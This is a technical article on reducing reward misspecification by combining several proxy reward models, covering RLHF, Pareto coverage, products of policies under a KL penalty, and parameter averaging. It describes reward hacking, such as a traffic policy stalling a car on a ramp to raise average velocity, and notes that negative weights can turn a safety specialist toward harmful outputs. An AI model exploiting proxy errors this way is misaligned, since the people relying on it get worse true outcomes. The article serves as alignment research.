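# Combining several proxy reward models: does it reduce reward misspecification when the user's true reward is a weighted mixture of them?

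## Reward models, misspecification and the claim to be tested

Developers train AI systems partly with a reward function, which scores each output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The true reward, written R*, is the function that gives each output the score the user would give it. Nobody has R* in full during training, so developers use a proxy reward, usually a second neural network that imitates human judgements. Reward misspecification is any difference between the reward developers optimise and the true reward that changes which behaviour scores best.

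One proposed remedy is to use many proxies. If each measures a different thing that people care about, such as accuracy or brevity, then some weighted mixture may match any given user. The task is then to find that user's weights, which are non-negative numbers w_1, ..., w_N that sum to one and set how much each proxy counts. This reduces misspecification provided that the user's reward is a weighted sum of things the proxies measure, the proxies stay accurate on the outputs that training favours, and somebody finds the weights and trains a system that is the best one for them. Adding proxies directly helps to cover more of what the user cares about, but it does not by itself make any proxy accurate, reveal the weights or make training succeed.

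Combining rewards is already common. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) describe the usual setup for language models, in which a verifier checks that an answer is correct, a second reward scores format, length or style, and engineers combine the two with a rule they tune for each project. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fixed weighted sum as the common choice.

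### Learning a reward from comparisons

Judging which of two answers is better takes much less skill and time than writing an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made ChatGPT possible, takes advantage of this. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on chatbot answers. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

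A reward model turns many thousands of such choices into a score. Engineers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a small one that produces a single number, R(x, y), for a prompt x and an output y. To fit the numbers to the choices they assume the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

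Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimises −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected one). This loss is 0.69 when the scores are tied, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2, so training adjusts the scores most strongly for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order.

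*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, because only the gaps between scores matter. Such a constant is harmless when reward models are mixed, but the size of the gaps can distort the mixture, because under this formula it reflects how consistently people chose. Suppose annotators agree nine times in ten about which of two summaries is more factual, and six times in ten about which has the better tone. The fitted gaps are about 2.2 and 0.4. Adding the two reward models with equal weights then gives factuality over five times the influence of tone on a typical pair, even if the engineer intended them to count equally.

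Developers then use the reward model to train the policy, which is the system viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each input. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters (the network's learned numbers, written θ) towards answers that score better. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this stage. The stage can have a large effect. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) note in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training.

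The objective has two parts:

maximise E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first part is the expected reward of the policy π. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages π from moving away from π_ref, the policy that training started from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the outputs π produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output is under π than under π_ref. If π always gives an answer that π_ref gave once in a thousand tries, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.69, so the change improves the objective only if it raises expected reward by more than 0.69. A larger β keeps π closer to π_ref.

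Developers use the KL penalty because they know the reward model is imperfect. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, a policy can drift far from its starting point and score well by exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues describe a pattern that Gao and others measured in a controlled study in 2023. As the policy moved away from the initial model, the proxy reward kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model, used in place of the true reward, rose and then fell. Optimisation that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward is called reward hacking. The KL penalty slows this decline in true reward but doesn't correct the proxy, and it also limits changes that would have been real improvements.

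### Regret and the Pareto front

Regret measures how much true reward a user loses when a policy is trained on a misspecified reward. Let J*(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π. The regret of π is the maximum of J* over all available policies, minus J*(π). It is zero when training has found the best policy for this user, even if the reward used in training was wrong.

The table gives invented numbers for a system that summarises news, with one reward for completeness and one for factuality. Only four policies are available. The last three columns give each policy's value to users who weight completeness and factuality differently.

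| Policy | Completeness | Factuality | User at 0.8 / 0.2 | User at 0.5 / 0.5 | User at 0.2 / 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Policy D is worse than B on both rewards, so no user who likes completeness and factuality has a reason to choose it. Moving between any two of A, B and C gains on one reward and loses on the other. These three policies make up the Pareto front, the set of policies for which any gain on one reward means a loss on another. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, also describe a coverage set, which contains a best policy for every user in some stated class. Here A, B and C are also a coverage set for all users whose reward is a weighted sum of the two columns.

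If a developer trains on completeness alone and gets A, the user at 0.2 / 0.8 receives 4.2 out of a possible 7.8, a regret of 3.6. Training on an equal mixture gives B and cuts that regret to 0.8. A user at 0.6 / 0.4 has no regret under the equal mixture, since B is the best policy for any weight on completeness between one third and two thirds. The training weights therefore don't have to match the user's exactly, as long as they lead to the same policy. Having only four policies leaves a good deal of room for error in the weights, but there may be much less with the enormous range of policies open to a language model.

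### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

So far the only error has been in the weights, but rewards can be misspecified in other ways too. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxies across four simulated environments (road traffic, a COVID response, an Atari game and insulin dosing) and divided them into three kinds. The traffic environment illustrates all three.

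- Wrong weights. The true reward combines commute time with acceleration, which matters for carbon emissions. The proxy contains both but counts acceleration too little.
- Wrong concept, which Pan and colleagues call ontological misspecification. The designer wants less congestion and measures it by average velocity instead of average commute time.
- Wrong scope. Monitoring every road costs too much, so a city monitors velocity on its highways only, and congestion moves to the local streets.

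When the proxy reward was average velocity, smaller policies learned to merge a car onto the highway, slightly disturbing the traffic already there. Larger policies stopped the car on the ramp and kept it there. Average velocity rose because the cars on the highway, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down. But average commute time got much worse because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

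Mixing proxies addresses wrong weights directly. If the sum already includes commute time and acceleration, some setting of their weights is correct. But reweighting can't turn velocity into commute time or make highway data cover side streets. For these errors of concept and scope, a mixture helps only if some proxy in it captures what the others miss, so adding more proxies that all measure highway speed would fix neither.

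Pan and colleagues' results are a little discouraging for combining proxies, because wrong weights, the error that mixing repairs most easily, led to low true reward least often. Of their four proxies with wrong weights, one produced a policy with low true reward. Three of the four with a wrong concept did, as did the single proxy with a wrong scope. Nine hand-built cases cannot establish rates, and the count understates the harm from wrong weights. It treats an Atari proxy that penalized jerky movement too little as harmless, although the true reward fell when training on that proxy ran for longer.

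The same cases can be read more hopefully, because two of the three harmful errors of concept were omissions. The COVID proxy ignored the political cost of restrictions, and the insulin proxy ignored the economic cost of treatment. Adding a proxy for the missing cost turns each error into a question of weights. A large and varied set of proxies ought to be useful in such cases.

### The claim and its five premises

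The idea of deliberately using a large and varied set of proxies comes from Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*. Their method trains a separate network on each proxy and then averages the networks' parameters. They prove that, under a stated hypothesis, this yields an optimal policy for any user whose reward is a weighted sum of the proxies. In their discussion of limitations, they acknowledge that the theory covers only such rewards and that weighted sums cannot express every kind of human preference. They then suggest, in a single sentence, that developers keep adding new and varied proxies so that weighted sums of them come closer to covering whatever matters in any user's reward. No theorem in the paper supports this suggestion, and the experiments use between two and five rewards at a time.

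Later research makes much the same assumption. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) models each user's reward as a weighted sum of base reward functions, with user-specific weights. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) comes closer to the coverage claim because it learns a set of reward features whose weighted sums can represent a new user, even one whose preferences are absent from the training data.

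Spelled out, the argument that more proxies reduce misspecification needs five premises.

1. The true reward is a weighted sum of criteria. In symbols, R*(x, y) = w_1 C_1(x, y) + ... + w_N C_N(x, y), where each C_i scores one thing the user cares about. This fits someone who trades completeness against factuality at a fixed rate. It does not fit someone for whom a false summary is worthless however complete it is.
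2. The proxies cover those criteria. For every C_i that carries weight there is a proxy R_i, or a combination of proxies, that measures it.
3. The learned proxies are accurate where optimisation leads. Good agreement with annotators on the answers they compared is not enough, because training moves the policy towards answers that nobody compared.
4. Someone can find the weights, by asking the user, watching the user's choices or testing candidates.
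5. Training reaches the best policy for those weights.

A little algebra shows where each premise does its work. Let J(π) be the expected value of a policy under the mixture of proxies, J*(π) its expected true reward as before, π_b the best policy for the user and π the policy that training delivers. Then

regret of π = [J*(π_b) − J(π_b)] + [J(π_b) − J(π)] + [J(π) − J*(π)]

The outer brackets are the mixture's errors. One is how much it underestimates the true reward of the best policy for the user, and the other is how much it overestimates the true reward of the trained policy. Premises 1 to 4 together would make both zero. The middle bracket can be positive only if training missed the best policy for the mixture, which premise 5 rules out.

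The last bracket is the dangerous one because optimisation tends to enlarge it. Optimisation searches for policies with a high J, and a policy can have a high J because it is good or because the proxies overrate it. Premise 3 is worded to reflect this. The KL penalty restrains the last bracket by keeping the policy near outputs that the proxies judge reasonably well, but it also stops the policy short of the highest J, which can enlarge the middle bracket.

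We can check this with the summariser. Suppose it is trained on equal weights for a user whose true weights are 0.8 / 0.2, so that π is B and π_b is A. The brackets are then 1.8, −1.0 and 0, which add up to the regret of 0.8 in the table. All of this regret comes from the failure of premise 4, since the two columns were correct and training found the best policy for the weights it had.

### Summing before training, or choosing afterwards

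"Using many proxies" can mean two different procedures. A developer can fix the weights, add the weighted proxies into one reward and train one policy on the total. Or the developer can train a policy for each proxy and use the user's preferences to choose or blend the policies after training. Hayes and colleagues recommend a single policy when the user's preferences are known and stable, and a set of policies when they are unknown or likely to change. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) splits the unknown case into one where the weights become explicit before anyone uses the system and one where users pick from the candidate policies without ever stating weights.

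Summing the rewards before training takes little compute, and most current systems combine their rewards this way. But it requires premise 4 to hold before anybody has seen what the weights produce. Hayes and colleagues call the usual routine, in which engineers set a reward, look at the behaviour and adjust, a "semi-blind manual process", and they object that it leaves engineers making trade-offs that belong to the people affected. Rame and colleagues note that even when the true reward is a weighted sum with known coefficients, training on that sum can give poor results, because the rewards pull the parameters in conflicting directions or vary on different scales. Li and colleagues show that the total reward can rise while correctness collapses, even when each reward is legitimate on its own.

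Choosing the weights after training postpones premise 4 but relies much more on premise 5, because training has to produce a good policy for every set of weights a user might have. One specialist per proxy is not enough for this. In the summariser example, the specialists are A and C, each worth 6 to a user who weights both rewards equally. That user's best policy is B, which is worth 7 and resembles neither specialist. The direct solution is to train many more policies, each on a different weighting. Rame and colleagues think this needs far more training runs than there are proxies, since a small change in preferences can call for a very different policy, so they tried averaging the specialists' parameters instead.

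## The guarantee when the user's reward is a weighted sum of the proxies

Rame and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that a Pareto coverage set contains a best policy for any user whose reward is a weighted sum of the proxies, w_1R_1 + ... + w_NR_N. A Pareto coverage set is a set that contains, for every available policy, a policy that is at least as good on every proxy.

Rame and colleagues state the lemma for the set of policies they get by averaging the specialists' parameters, and they assume that this set is a Pareto coverage set. The proof does not use the averaging. "Best" means best among the policies that one shared fine-tuning procedure can reach, so better data or a better algorithm could still produce a better policy.

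### The proof and a small repair

Let J_i(π) be the expected value of proxy R_i under policy π. The user's expected reward under π is then J(π) = w_1J_1(π) + ... + w_NJ_N(π). The proof has four steps.

1. Let π_w be a policy that maximises J.
2. Suppose π_w is not on the Pareto front. Then some policy π′ has J_i(π′) ≥ J_i(π_w) for every i, and a strictly higher value for at least one i.
3. Multiply each inequality by its weight and add them up. This gives J(π′) > J(π_w), which contradicts step 1, so π_w is on the front after all.
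4. A set that covers the front contains a policy with the same J_i as π_w for every i. It therefore has the same J, and it is optimal too.

Step 3 fails if the only strict inequality belongs to a proxy with zero weight. In the summariser example, policy A scored 9 for completeness and 3 for factuality. A policy E that scored 9 and 2 would be a best policy for a user who cares only about completeness, even though A dominates it. The strict inequality (3 against 2) has zero weight, so both weighted sums equal 9 and there is no contradiction.

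The conclusion still holds. Among the maximisers of J, we can choose one with the highest unweighted sum J_1 + ... + J_N (one always exists if the number of policies is finite). Any policy that dominated it would also maximise J and would have a higher unweighted sum, which contradicts our choice. This maximiser is therefore on the front, and step 4 applies to it. In the example, we choose A over E.

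The result follows more directly from the definition of a Pareto coverage set in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, which requires the set to contain some π′ with J_i(π′) ≥ J_i(π_w) for every i. Then J(π′) ≥ J(π_w), so π′ is optimal even if some weights are zero.

### Linear users need a smaller set

A Pareto coverage set contains more policies than these users need. Suppose the summariser had a policy F that scored 8 for completeness and 4.5 for factuality. F is on the Pareto front, since A is less factual and B (7 on both) is less complete. But no user with a weighted-sum reward would choose F, because it beats A only if the weight on completeness is below 0.6 and beats B only if that weight is above 0.71.

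A convex coverage set needs only a best policy for every possible set of weights, so it can leave out policies like F. In this example, A, B and C form such a set without F. Hayes and colleagues note that convex coverage sets are often much smaller than the full front.

Randomising also makes F unnecessary. A system that used A for half its summaries and B for the rest would average 8 for completeness and 5 for factuality, which beats F. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) notes that if randomised policies are acceptable, the Pareto front consists of exactly the policies that are best for some weighting. The survey concludes that a full Pareto coverage set is needed only when preferences may be non-linear and randomising is ruled out, as it might be when choosing a patient's treatment.

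The lemma therefore seems to add little, because a convex coverage set by definition contains an optimal policy for every user whose reward is a weighted sum of the proxies. All the difficulty is in finding that set.

With two rewards and perfect training, a developer can get it in a finite number of runs. Let w be the weight on completeness. A is worth 3 + 6w, B is worth 7 and C is worth 9 − 6w. Training at w = 1 finds A, and training at w = 0 finds C. Their values cross at w = 1/2, where both are worth 6, and training there finds B. The values now cross at w = 1/3 and w = 2/3, and training at those two points finds no policy worth more than 7. The developer can stop after these five runs because the value of the best policy is a convex function of w, so it cannot rise above the straight lines joining the best values at neighboring tested weights.

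This doesn't work for language models. We have no proof that any training run found the best policy, and the policies form a continuum, so new crossings keep appearing. The survey similarly points out that, for ordinary single-reward methods, there are infinitely many weightings, so guaranteeing that a finite number of runs covers them all would be a nontrivial result.

### An exact solution under a KL penalty

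The KL penalty makes the problem much easier. Consider a single prompt and a single reward R. The objective is

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where both sums run over all outputs y. Now define a new policy

π_R(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β log(π_R(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, π_ref cancels and leaves

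objective = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_R)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π_R are identical. The best policy is therefore π_R, which is the reference policy with each output's probability multiplied by exp(R/β) and then rescaled.

Suppose a developer trains one specialist for each proxy, all from the same π_ref with the same β, and each reaches its optimum π_i ∝ π_ref · exp(R_i/β). Raise each specialist's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiply:

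∏ π_i^(w_i) ∝ π_ref^(w_1 + ... + w_N) · exp((w_1R_1 + ... + w_NR_N)/β)

The weights sum to one, so π_ref appears exactly once, and the right-hand side is the optimum for the mixture. N training runs are therefore enough to give the best penalised policy for every set of weights.

The following example has three possible outputs, a uniform π_ref, β = 1 and equal weights.

| Output | R_1 | R_2 | π_1 | π_2 | Geometric mean, rescaled | Arithmetic mean |
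|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.574 | 0.078 | 0.274 | 0.326 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.078 | 0.574 | 0.274 | 0.326 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.452 | 0.348 |

The mixture rewards are 1, 1 and 1.5. Their exponentials are 2.72, 2.72 and 4.48, and dividing by the total gives (0.274, 0.274, 0.452), exactly the rescaled geometric mean. Its expected mixture reward is 1.23. The arithmetic mean, which amounts to tossing a coin to decide which specialist answers, has an expected mixture reward of 1.17, no more than either specialist alone. The geometric mean does better because it favours an output that both specialists produce fairly often over one that either of them rarely produces.

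The advantage is smaller once we count the penalty, because the geometric mean is further from π_ref. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) gives the shortfall of any policy as β times its KL divergence from the optimum, as in the derivation above. The arithmetic mean's shortfall is 0.022.

"Optimum" here also refers to the penalised objective. A policy that always gave output 3 would earn 1.5, so the exact solution has a regret of 0.27 even with perfect proxies and weights. Lowering β reduces this regret.

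All specialists are required to share the same β because different values change the effective weights on their rewards. Suppose an engineer trains a factuality specialist at β = 0.05 and a tone specialist at β = 0.1, then multiplies them with equal weights. The exponent becomes 10R_1 + 5R_2, so the result is optimal for a user who gives factuality two thirds of the weight. The engineer can correct for this if they know both values of β.

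The derivation requires only that the weights sum to one, so some can be negative. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested weights as extreme as 5 on a helpfulness specialist and −4 on a harmlessness specialist. The harmlessness score fell from −8.3 with the helpfulness specialist alone to −14.9. Anyone who can combine the two models' probabilities can therefore use the safety-trained model to make outputs more harmful.

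### Which penalties allow this

Shi and colleagues extend the formula beyond the KL divergence to a family called f-divergences. Each takes the average, over outputs drawn from π_ref, of f(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the usual KL penalty. Let f′ be the derivative of f. For suitable f the optimum for the mixture is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹( w_1 f′(π_1(y)/π_ref(y)) + ... + w_N f′(π_N(y)/π_ref(y)) − Z )

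where Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. Applying f′ to a specialist's probability ratio recovers the reward it was trained on, up to scale and an added constant. The formula averages the recovered rewards and converts the average back into a probability. With the KL penalty f′ is a logarithm, and averaging logarithms gives the product of policies.

Recovering rewards this way requires f to be a barrier function, meaning it has no finite slope at zero. Such a penalty keeps the probability of every output that π_ref can produce above zero, so each output's probability still reflects its reward. The KL penalty has this property, but penalties based on total variation or the chi-squared divergence do not.

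Without a barrier, no method that combines policies can be reliable. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with four outputs and no penalty. Output 1 scores 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and output 2 does the reverse. Of outputs 3 and 4, one scores 1/2 on both rewards and the other scores 0 on both. The specialist for the first reward always gives output 1, and the specialist for the second always gives output 2. A user with equal weights wants the output that scores 1/2 on both, but there is no way to tell from the specialists whether that is output 3 or output 4. The summariser had the same problem, since A and C contain no information about B.

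Their theorem generalises the example. For any penalty without a barrier, any method that uses only π_ref, the specialists and the weights, and any number C, there are rewards for which the method falls short of another policy by at least C. This covers parameter averaging and their own method. However, it is a worst-case result and doesn't apply to a method that can also use the reward models.

### From whole responses to single tokens

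The product formula gives probabilities for whole responses, but language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rescaling the probabilities would also require a sum over every possible response. Shi and colleagues avoid this sum in two steps.

Multi-objective decoding looks for the response most likely under π_ref among those whose mixture reward reaches some threshold, rather than sampling from the optimal policy. The response with the highest unscaled value in the formula above provably solves this problem for some threshold, though the user doesn't get to choose which. The method searches for that response greedily. At each step, it multiplies the specialists' probabilities, each raised to its weight, and picks the token with the highest product. In practice this means taking a weighted sum of the specialists' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities.

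The greedy search is an approximation, and so is sampling token by token from the same products. Kurennoy and colleagues show the error in sampling with a small example. Two policies with equal weights write two-token responses, and both start with token 0 with probability 3/8 and token 1 with probability 5/8. After token 0, both policies give each of two continuations probability 1/2. After token 1, one policy gives the two continuations probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The products for the continuations therefore add up to 1 after token 0, but only 2√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6 after token 1. Since 3/8 × 1 = 5/8 × 0.6, the correct distribution starts with each token half the time. Token-by-token sampling still starts with token 1 with probability 5/8, because its first step doesn't account for the later disagreement.

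Kurennoy and colleagues analyse a correction for this, a form of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The system writes several complete responses and records how strongly the policies disagreed along each one. It starts with the first response as its current choice and compares the current choice with each of the others in turn. It always switches if the other response has less disagreement, but only sometimes if it has more. In the example, a single comparison lowers the share of responses that start with token 1 from 0.625 to 0.531. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that this procedure ends up at least as close to the correct distribution as the common alternative of drawing one candidate in proportion to its corrective weight.

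On grade-school maths problems, with one specialist for accuracy and another for brevity, choosing among three candidates raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points and shortened answers by 11 to 26 tokens, but required generating about three times as much text. A majority vote among 17 candidates was more accurate than the correction applied to the same 17, but gave longer answers.

The results for helpfulness and harmlessness were worse. With 17 candidates, harmlessness rose and helpfulness fell at all three weightings tested, and the weighted total fell at two of them. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns the penalised objective and assumes perfectly trained specialists. But a user who wants a high weighted reward may get a lower one as the procedure moves closer to the theoretical target. Long responses are also a problem, because the procedure can only return a response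 it has generated. For responses built by repeating the two-token example, the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with length.

### Imperfect specialists

Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, so Shi and colleagues bound the resulting shortfall. Suppose each specialist's log-probability for every response is within L of its ideal value, and the KL divergence from π_ref to each specialist, trained or ideal, is at most C. Then the product falls short of the best penalised objective by at most 2β · exp(C) · L.

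The factor exp(C) is unnecessary. A weighted average of errors no larger than L is also no larger than L, and rescaling the product adds at most another L. The logarithms of the actual and ideal probabilities therefore differ by at most 2L, so the KL divergence between the two products is also at most 2L.

Even the improved bound may allow a large loss, because L has to cover the total error on the worst response. If a specialist's log-probabilities are off by 0.05 in the same direction on every token, the errors add up to 10 over a 200-token response. At β = 0.1, the bound then allows a loss of 2 reward units, the gap at which people prefer the better answer 88% of the time.

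Errors in very small probabilities can do real harm. In the three-output example with β = 0.1, the ideal specialist for R_1 produces output 1 about 99.3% of the time, output 3 about 0.7% of the time, and output 2 about twice in a billion. The specialist for R_2 has the same probabilities with outputs 1 and 2 swapped. Their product gives output 3 a probability of 98.7%, even though each specialist rarely produces it.

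Suppose each trained specialist gives the other's most likely output once in ten thousand samples instead of twice in a billion. This error would be hard to notice by reading samples, but the product would give output 3 only 25% of the time, and the expected mixture reward would fall from 1.49 to 1.13. Such errors seem likely because reinforcement learning adjusts a policy using sampled outputs, so it has little effect on outputs that are almost never sampled. A barrier function keeps the necessary information in the specialists, but when the penalty is weak, that information is in probabilities that training may get wrong.

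### How well it works in practice

In their main test with three objectives, Shi and colleagues trained separate versions of the language model Llama 2 7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, multi-objective decoding scored 0.44 on the weighted reward and parameter averaging scored 0.39, which is the 12.8% improvement in their abstract. The percentage means little, because adding 1 to every reward would reduce it to 3.6% without changing any of the policies. Decoding scored higher at seven of the ten weightings that mixed all three objectives. Averaging scored higher at the other three, all of which gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4.

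Shi and colleagues' table also gives scores for the three specialists. At equal weights, the humour specialist alone has a weighted reward of about 0.65, well above either blend. At all ten weightings, the best single specialist has a higher weighted reward than both decoding and averaging. By these reward models' scores, a user with a weighted-sum reward would have done better to pick the best specialist than to blend them.

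One possible explanation is that specialists trained on conflicting rewards partly cancel out when multiplied, which leaves the product close to π_ref. In the three-output example with β = 1, each specialist's KL divergence from π_ref is 0.21, but their product's is only 0.03. The blends may then have a lower reward and still do better on the penalised objective. Shi and colleagues couldn't check this, because their method picks tokens greedily and so provides no distribution whose divergence they could measure. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how close multi-objective decoding came to the theoretical optimum. The experiment also used the same reward models for training and evaluation, so it didn't test whether people would prefer the results.

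If a blend is too cautious, a developer can weaken the penalty without retraining. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that raising an aligned policy to the power λ, multiplying by π_ref to the power 1 − λ and rescaling gives the optimum for a penalty of β/λ. In the three-output example, applying this to the product with λ = 2 raises the probability of output 3 from 0.45 to 0.58. They also use a token-by-token approximation. The approach has limits, and in one of their examples a chat model's refusal to help with credit card fraud began to lose coherence at λ = 10.

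*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) later extended the idea to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. If each step follows a normal distribution, the weighted product of two steps is also normal, so the combined step has an exact formula. Generating a whole image by combining each step separately is still an approximation. In tests on the image generator SDXL, the method matched retrained models closely, with an average error of 0.0004 on a preference score whose standard deviation was 0.0014. Those tests varied the strength of the penalty on one reward. *DeRaDiff* also proves an extension to several rewards.

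Other recent methods depend less on the exact formula. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds process reward models, which score partial answers, to choose between continuations. One such model, trained on seven objectives, improved on the base model in all of them but didn't beat the best specialised scorer on any. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) studies a single policy that receives the user's weights as an input. This avoids running several specialists at once, but getting good results at every weighting then depends on how well training covered the range of weights.

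### Optimal for the learned proxies

All of these results concern the proxies as learned. Suppose the true reward is w_1C_1 + ... + w_NC_N, as in the first premise, and each proxy R_i equals its criterion C_i plus an error e_i. With perfect specialists and exact sampling, the product of policies is proportional to

π_ref · exp((R* + w_1e_1 + ... + w_Ne_N)/β)

The errors enter the exponent in the same way as the true reward. If a proxy with weight 0.5 overrates an output by 1 and β is 0.1, the output becomes e⁵, or about 148, times more likely relative to outputs that the proxies score correctly. Better training and better sampling can shrink only the middle bracket in the earlier breakdown of regret, the shortfall on the mixture itself. They bring the policy closer to the optimum for the learned proxies, which reflects those proxies' errors.

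## Averaging the parameters of separately trained models

Multiplying the specialists' probabilities requires running every specialist for every token. Rame and colleagues propose rewarded soups, a method that instead averages the specialists' parameters into a single network, which takes no more compute to run than one specialist. But a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the parameters of two good networks could easily produce a bad one.

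The method has three steps.

1. The developer takes one pretrained network and fine-tunes a separate copy on each proxy R_1, ..., R_N. This gives N specialists with parameters θ_1, ..., θ_N.
2. Once the developer knows the user's preferences, they pick coefficients λ_1, ..., λ_N, which are non-negative and sum to one, and compute θ_λ = λ_1θ_1 + ... + λ_Nθ_N.
3. The network with parameters θ_λ serves that user.

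The coefficients λ set how much each specialist contributes to the average. The simplest choice is to set λ equal to the user's weights w, but the two can differ. The developer can also try many coefficients on held-out prompts and keep the ones that score best on the user's reward. This requires no further training, whereas retraining would require a separate run for every weighting of interest.

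### Two working hypotheses

Rame and colleagues base the method on two hypotheses, which they mostly test rather than prove. Let J_k(θ) be the expected value of proxy R_k for the network with parameters θ. The first hypothesis is that, for every proxy k and all coefficients,

J_k(λ_1θ_1 + ... + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ_1J_k(θ_1) + ... + λ_NJ_k(θ_N)

In words, an averaged network scores at least as well on each reward as the average of the specialists' scores. This extends linear mode connectivity, the property that performance stays high along the straight line between two sets of parameters. If summarisers A (9 for completeness, 3 for factuality) and C (3 and 9) were the specialists, the network halfway between them would have to score at least 6 on both.

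That is a weak guarantee. A user with equal weights already gets 6 from A or C alone. More generally, under the hypothesis, a user with a weighted-sum reward is guaranteed only an average of the specialists' values, which can't exceed the value of the best specialist. The hypothesis rules out a collapse in the averaged model's performance, but it gives no reason to prefer that model to a specialist.

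The reason is the second hypothesis, that the set of all averages, {λ_1θ_1 + ... + λ_Nθ_N}, is a Pareto coverage set, as Lemma 1 assumes. For this to hold in the example, some λ would have to give a network at least as good as B, which scores 7 on both rewards.

Even the first hypothesis can fail. In Shi and colleagues' three-objective experiment, the network made by averaging the three specialists' parameters equally scored 0.22 on harmlessness and 0.46 on humour, below the specialists' mean scores of 0.31 and 0.60. The averaged network beat the mean only on helpfulness, with 0.49 against 0.32.

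### Why the specialists need a shared starting point

Suppose a very small network computes a · b · x from an input x. The settings a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 both give the output x, but their average, a = b = 0, always outputs zero.

Shi and colleagues produced the same effect in a real language model. They trained one T5-large model for relevance and another for factuality, and averages of their parameters performed about as well as multi-objective decoding. They then flipped the signs in the last two layers of one model. This didn't change the model's behaviour, because attention layers multiply two parameter matrices together and flipping the signs of both leaves the output unchanged. But the averages became noticeably worse.

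Fine-tuning from a shared starting point makes such mismatches unlikely because the specialists' parameters stay close together. Rame and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to show that, for nearby specialists, the averaged network's output differs from the average of the specialists' outputs by an amount proportional to the squared distance between their parameters. They note that connectivity doesn't hold for networks trained from scratch. Longer fine-tuning could also be a problem because the specialists may drift further apart, but the averages still performed well when Rame and colleagues doubled the training for news summaries and image captions.

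### What can be proved for quadratic rewards

The second hypothesis is provable in a simplified setting where each expected reward is a quadratic function of the parameters. This is a reasonable approximation when the networks are close together. Suppose first that each reward falls at the same rate in every direction from its specialist:

J_i(θ) = J_i(θ_i) − η_i ‖θ − θ_i‖²

The curvature η_i measures how quickly the reward falls. Setting the gradient of w_1J_1 + ... + w_NJ_N to zero gives the user's best parameters:

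θ = (w_1η_1θ_1 + ... + w_Nη_Nθ_N) / (w_1η_1 + ... + w_Nη_N)

This is an average of the specialists, with λ_i proportional to w_iη_i. Rame and colleagues' Lemma 2 therefore guarantees that some average is optimal, but λ = w is optimal only if all the curvatures are equal. If R_2 has four times the curvature of R_1, the optimal λ_2 for a user with equal weights is 0.8. Multiplying a reward model's scores by four also multiplies its curvature by four, so the optimal λ depends on the reward models' arbitrary scales. Testing several values of λ on held-out prompts avoids this problem.

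Real networks are more sensitive to some parameters than to others. Lemma 3 covers two rewards and gives each parameter j its own curvatures, η_1^j and η_2^j. Let w be the user's weight on R_2. The ideal coefficient for that parameter is

λ^j = wη_2^j / ((1 − w)η_1^j + wη_2^j)

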